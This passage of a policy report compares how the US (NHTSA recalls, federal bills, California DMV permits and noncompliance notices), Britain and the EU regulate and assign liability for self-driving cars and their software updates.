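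Federal law is looser before a car goes on the road. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) describes federal standards for features such as mirrors, seat belts and airbags. None of these standards tests how well software drives, while every state makes new drivers take a test. Recall law also lets a company keep running recalled cars while it works on a remedy, unless NHTSA or a state intervenes.

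The duty to recall depends on a maker being able to repair what it made, which was already true of brakes and steering columns in 1966. Recalls suit software faults especially well when engineers can find the exact cause. In October 2021, a test car from the Chinese company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a street sign in California. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a diagnostic function may have mistaken a tiny rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code, and NHTSA accepted a recall of three vehicles as sufficient.

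If a recall query convinces NHTSA that a remedy was inadequate and the company refuses to file a new or wider recall, the agency can hold a hearing, order further action and seek civil penalties. These penalties can exceed $100 million for a related series of violations. Tesla faced a recall query before Waymo did. NHTSA opened it in April 2024 to examine Tesla's recall of about two million cars with Autopilot, after crashes involving cars that already had the recall's software update.

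A maker that does not repair a car adequately within a reasonable time has to replace it or refund the price, but this sanction makes little sense for robotaxis because Waymo would be refunding itself. NHTSA's power over time and information is more useful. NHTSA investigations generally take 4 to 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service. At that pace, the school-bus query opened in November 2026 would end between March 2027 and May 2028.

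### Federal rules and bills

NHTSA is working on its first tests of driving behaviour. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective standards that make clear to manufacturers whether their vehicles comply. He hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The Office of Management and Budget lists the project at its earliest stage, with a first request for comments due in October 2026, and classifies it as deregulatory because one federal method would replace differing state rules.

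Such tests would resemble a human driving test. A learner who stops correctly for one bus will probably stop for the next, but engineers could tune software to a published set of scenarios without making it much better elsewhere. Regulators could reduce this risk by varying the details of each scenario and repeating the tests after software updates.

NHTSA is removing rules that assume a human driver. In June 2026, it proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in cars that no person will ever drive. For now, a company whose vehicles do not meet the standards can apply for an exemption to put up to 2,500 of them on the road each year. By March 2026, NHTSA had granted one such exemption, to the delivery company Nuro, and was considering another for Zoox. It had completed only one rule on automated vehicles since 2018 and had ten more in progress.

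Congress has not passed a general law on self-driving cars. The SELF DRIVE Act would require a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough. It would stop states from restricting vehicles whose makers have a compliant safety case, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026) reported that the bill passed a House subcommittee 12 to 11 in February, with every Democrat opposed.

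A bill on driverless trucks had much broader support. A House committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act by 62 votes to 2 in May, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The bill would give the government two years to write a standard requiring makers to show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as a human-driven vehicle. Vehicles carrying mainly children, or cargo that needs hazardous-material placards, would still need a person on board. Time that remote staff spend monitoring a truck would count towards the legal limit on driving hours.

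The truck rules are part of a highway funding bill that Congress was due to pass by 30 September. In July, a Senate committee chair was planning to extend the existing law until 11 December instead (Ogozalek (2026), in *Capito eyes highway extension through Dec. 11 in spending stopgap*). The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### California's permits and notices

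California tests and licenses human drivers and requires permits for self-driving cars. Under its April 2026 rules, a company must test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and prepare a safety case, before it applies to offer a commercial service (California DMV). A Californian under 18 needs 50 hours of supervised practice, or about 1,500 miles at 30 mph. The company must complete far more miles, but its software could soon be driving thousands of cars.

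Until this year, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it did so to just two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV had no formal power to restrict the service without stopping it entirely, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. It can now limit the number of cars and the areas, roads, hours and weather they drive in, or require a person in the car. It used these powers to take Waymo off freeways in November.

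To have a restriction lifted, a company submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem. A suspended driver usually gets their licence back after serving a set period and paying a fee, without having to show that they now drive better. California is stricter with companies in this respect because software can be fixed.

California is much looser about individual violations. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance. Officers leave it with the car's registration papers, hand it to a company employee at the scene or send it to the company. The company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marked the driving as dangerous, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

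A notice carries no set fine and no points. According to the California State Assembly paper, it was unclear what the DMV would do with a notice, and police do not have to send the department a copy. The DMV therefore depends on the company to report its own violations, though a company that does not can lose its permit.

It makes some sense to give human drivers tickets and self-driving car companies notices, because a ticket is meant to make a person more careful and a $300 fine would hardly affect Waymo. A notice is closer to a bug report, and the DMV can ask for video and data on the car's speed and braking, but this only helps if someone acts on it. The points system for human drivers sets in advance what happens after a fourth offence, while a company with 40 notices faces no comparable limit.

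Other parts of the rules deal with failures that human drivers do not share. During the San Francisco blackout, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and were kept on hold for 53 minutes during one call. Companies must now answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an order. When a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, the company must report whether any of its other cars were stuck at the same time. It must also report total miles so that regulators can calculate how often such failures happen.

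### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The principles must also aim to make roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

British criminal law applies almost the same words to people, since driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver is an offence. But nobody measures whether drivers as a group meet that standard, and many do not. In the earlier example of 100 drivers, the ten most dangerous doubled the average risk, so a car that had to match the other 90 would need to be twice as safe as average. Regulators will have to decide how to measure whether a car meets the standard without mileage figures for careful drivers.

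The company behind an authorised car is responsible for how it drives. Regulators can fine the company, or change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. The Act is therefore more lenient about individual errors, which lead to regulatory action instead of a conviction. It is much stricter about honesty. Withholding safety information from regulators, or giving them false information, is a crime, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured.

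The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future harm, without assigning blame. Air accident investigators already work this way. The approach suits machine drivers because engineers can trace an error and correct it throughout a fleet.

In Britain, a separate 2018 law covers compensation. If a self-driving car causes an accident, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the maker. Under this law, the Santa Monica family would have to show that the car caused the injury, but not that the software was defective. The law is meant to spare victims a technical dispute, whether or not anyone can fix the fault.

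Most of the detailed rules are still to come. The government called for evidence on the safety principles in 2025 and on the wider regulations that December. It planned to allow pilots of commercial passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

### Europe's liability for updates

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, so it can cover robotaxis that their makers may never sell. It treats software as a product, and it considers a product defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim does not have to prove carelessness.

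Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If it refuses, they presume the product was defective. They can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult, as long as the victim shows that a defect was likely. These rules address the cost of expert evidence, which makes small claims against software companies hard to bring in the United States.

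The contrast with human drivers is smaller in some member states than in the US. In Germany, the keeper of any car is liable for injuries it causes even if nobody drove badly, though the maximum payment is twice as high if an automated system was driving. In France, a child hit by a car is almost always entitled to compensation. The directive may therefore matter most to insurers, who can pay the victim and then pursue the maker.

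The directive is stricter about updates because companies can fix software after a product has reached the market. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses that defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If Waymo ran such a service in Europe and knew how to stop its cars from passing school buses, it could be liable for leaving the old software in place.

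The directive also protects companies that keep improving their cars, since a court may not find a product defective only because a better version came out later. An update that limits the car's speed near schools would not by itself prove that the previous software was defective. But if an update changes the car substantially, the law treats the car as a new product, and the usual ten-year limit on claims starts again.
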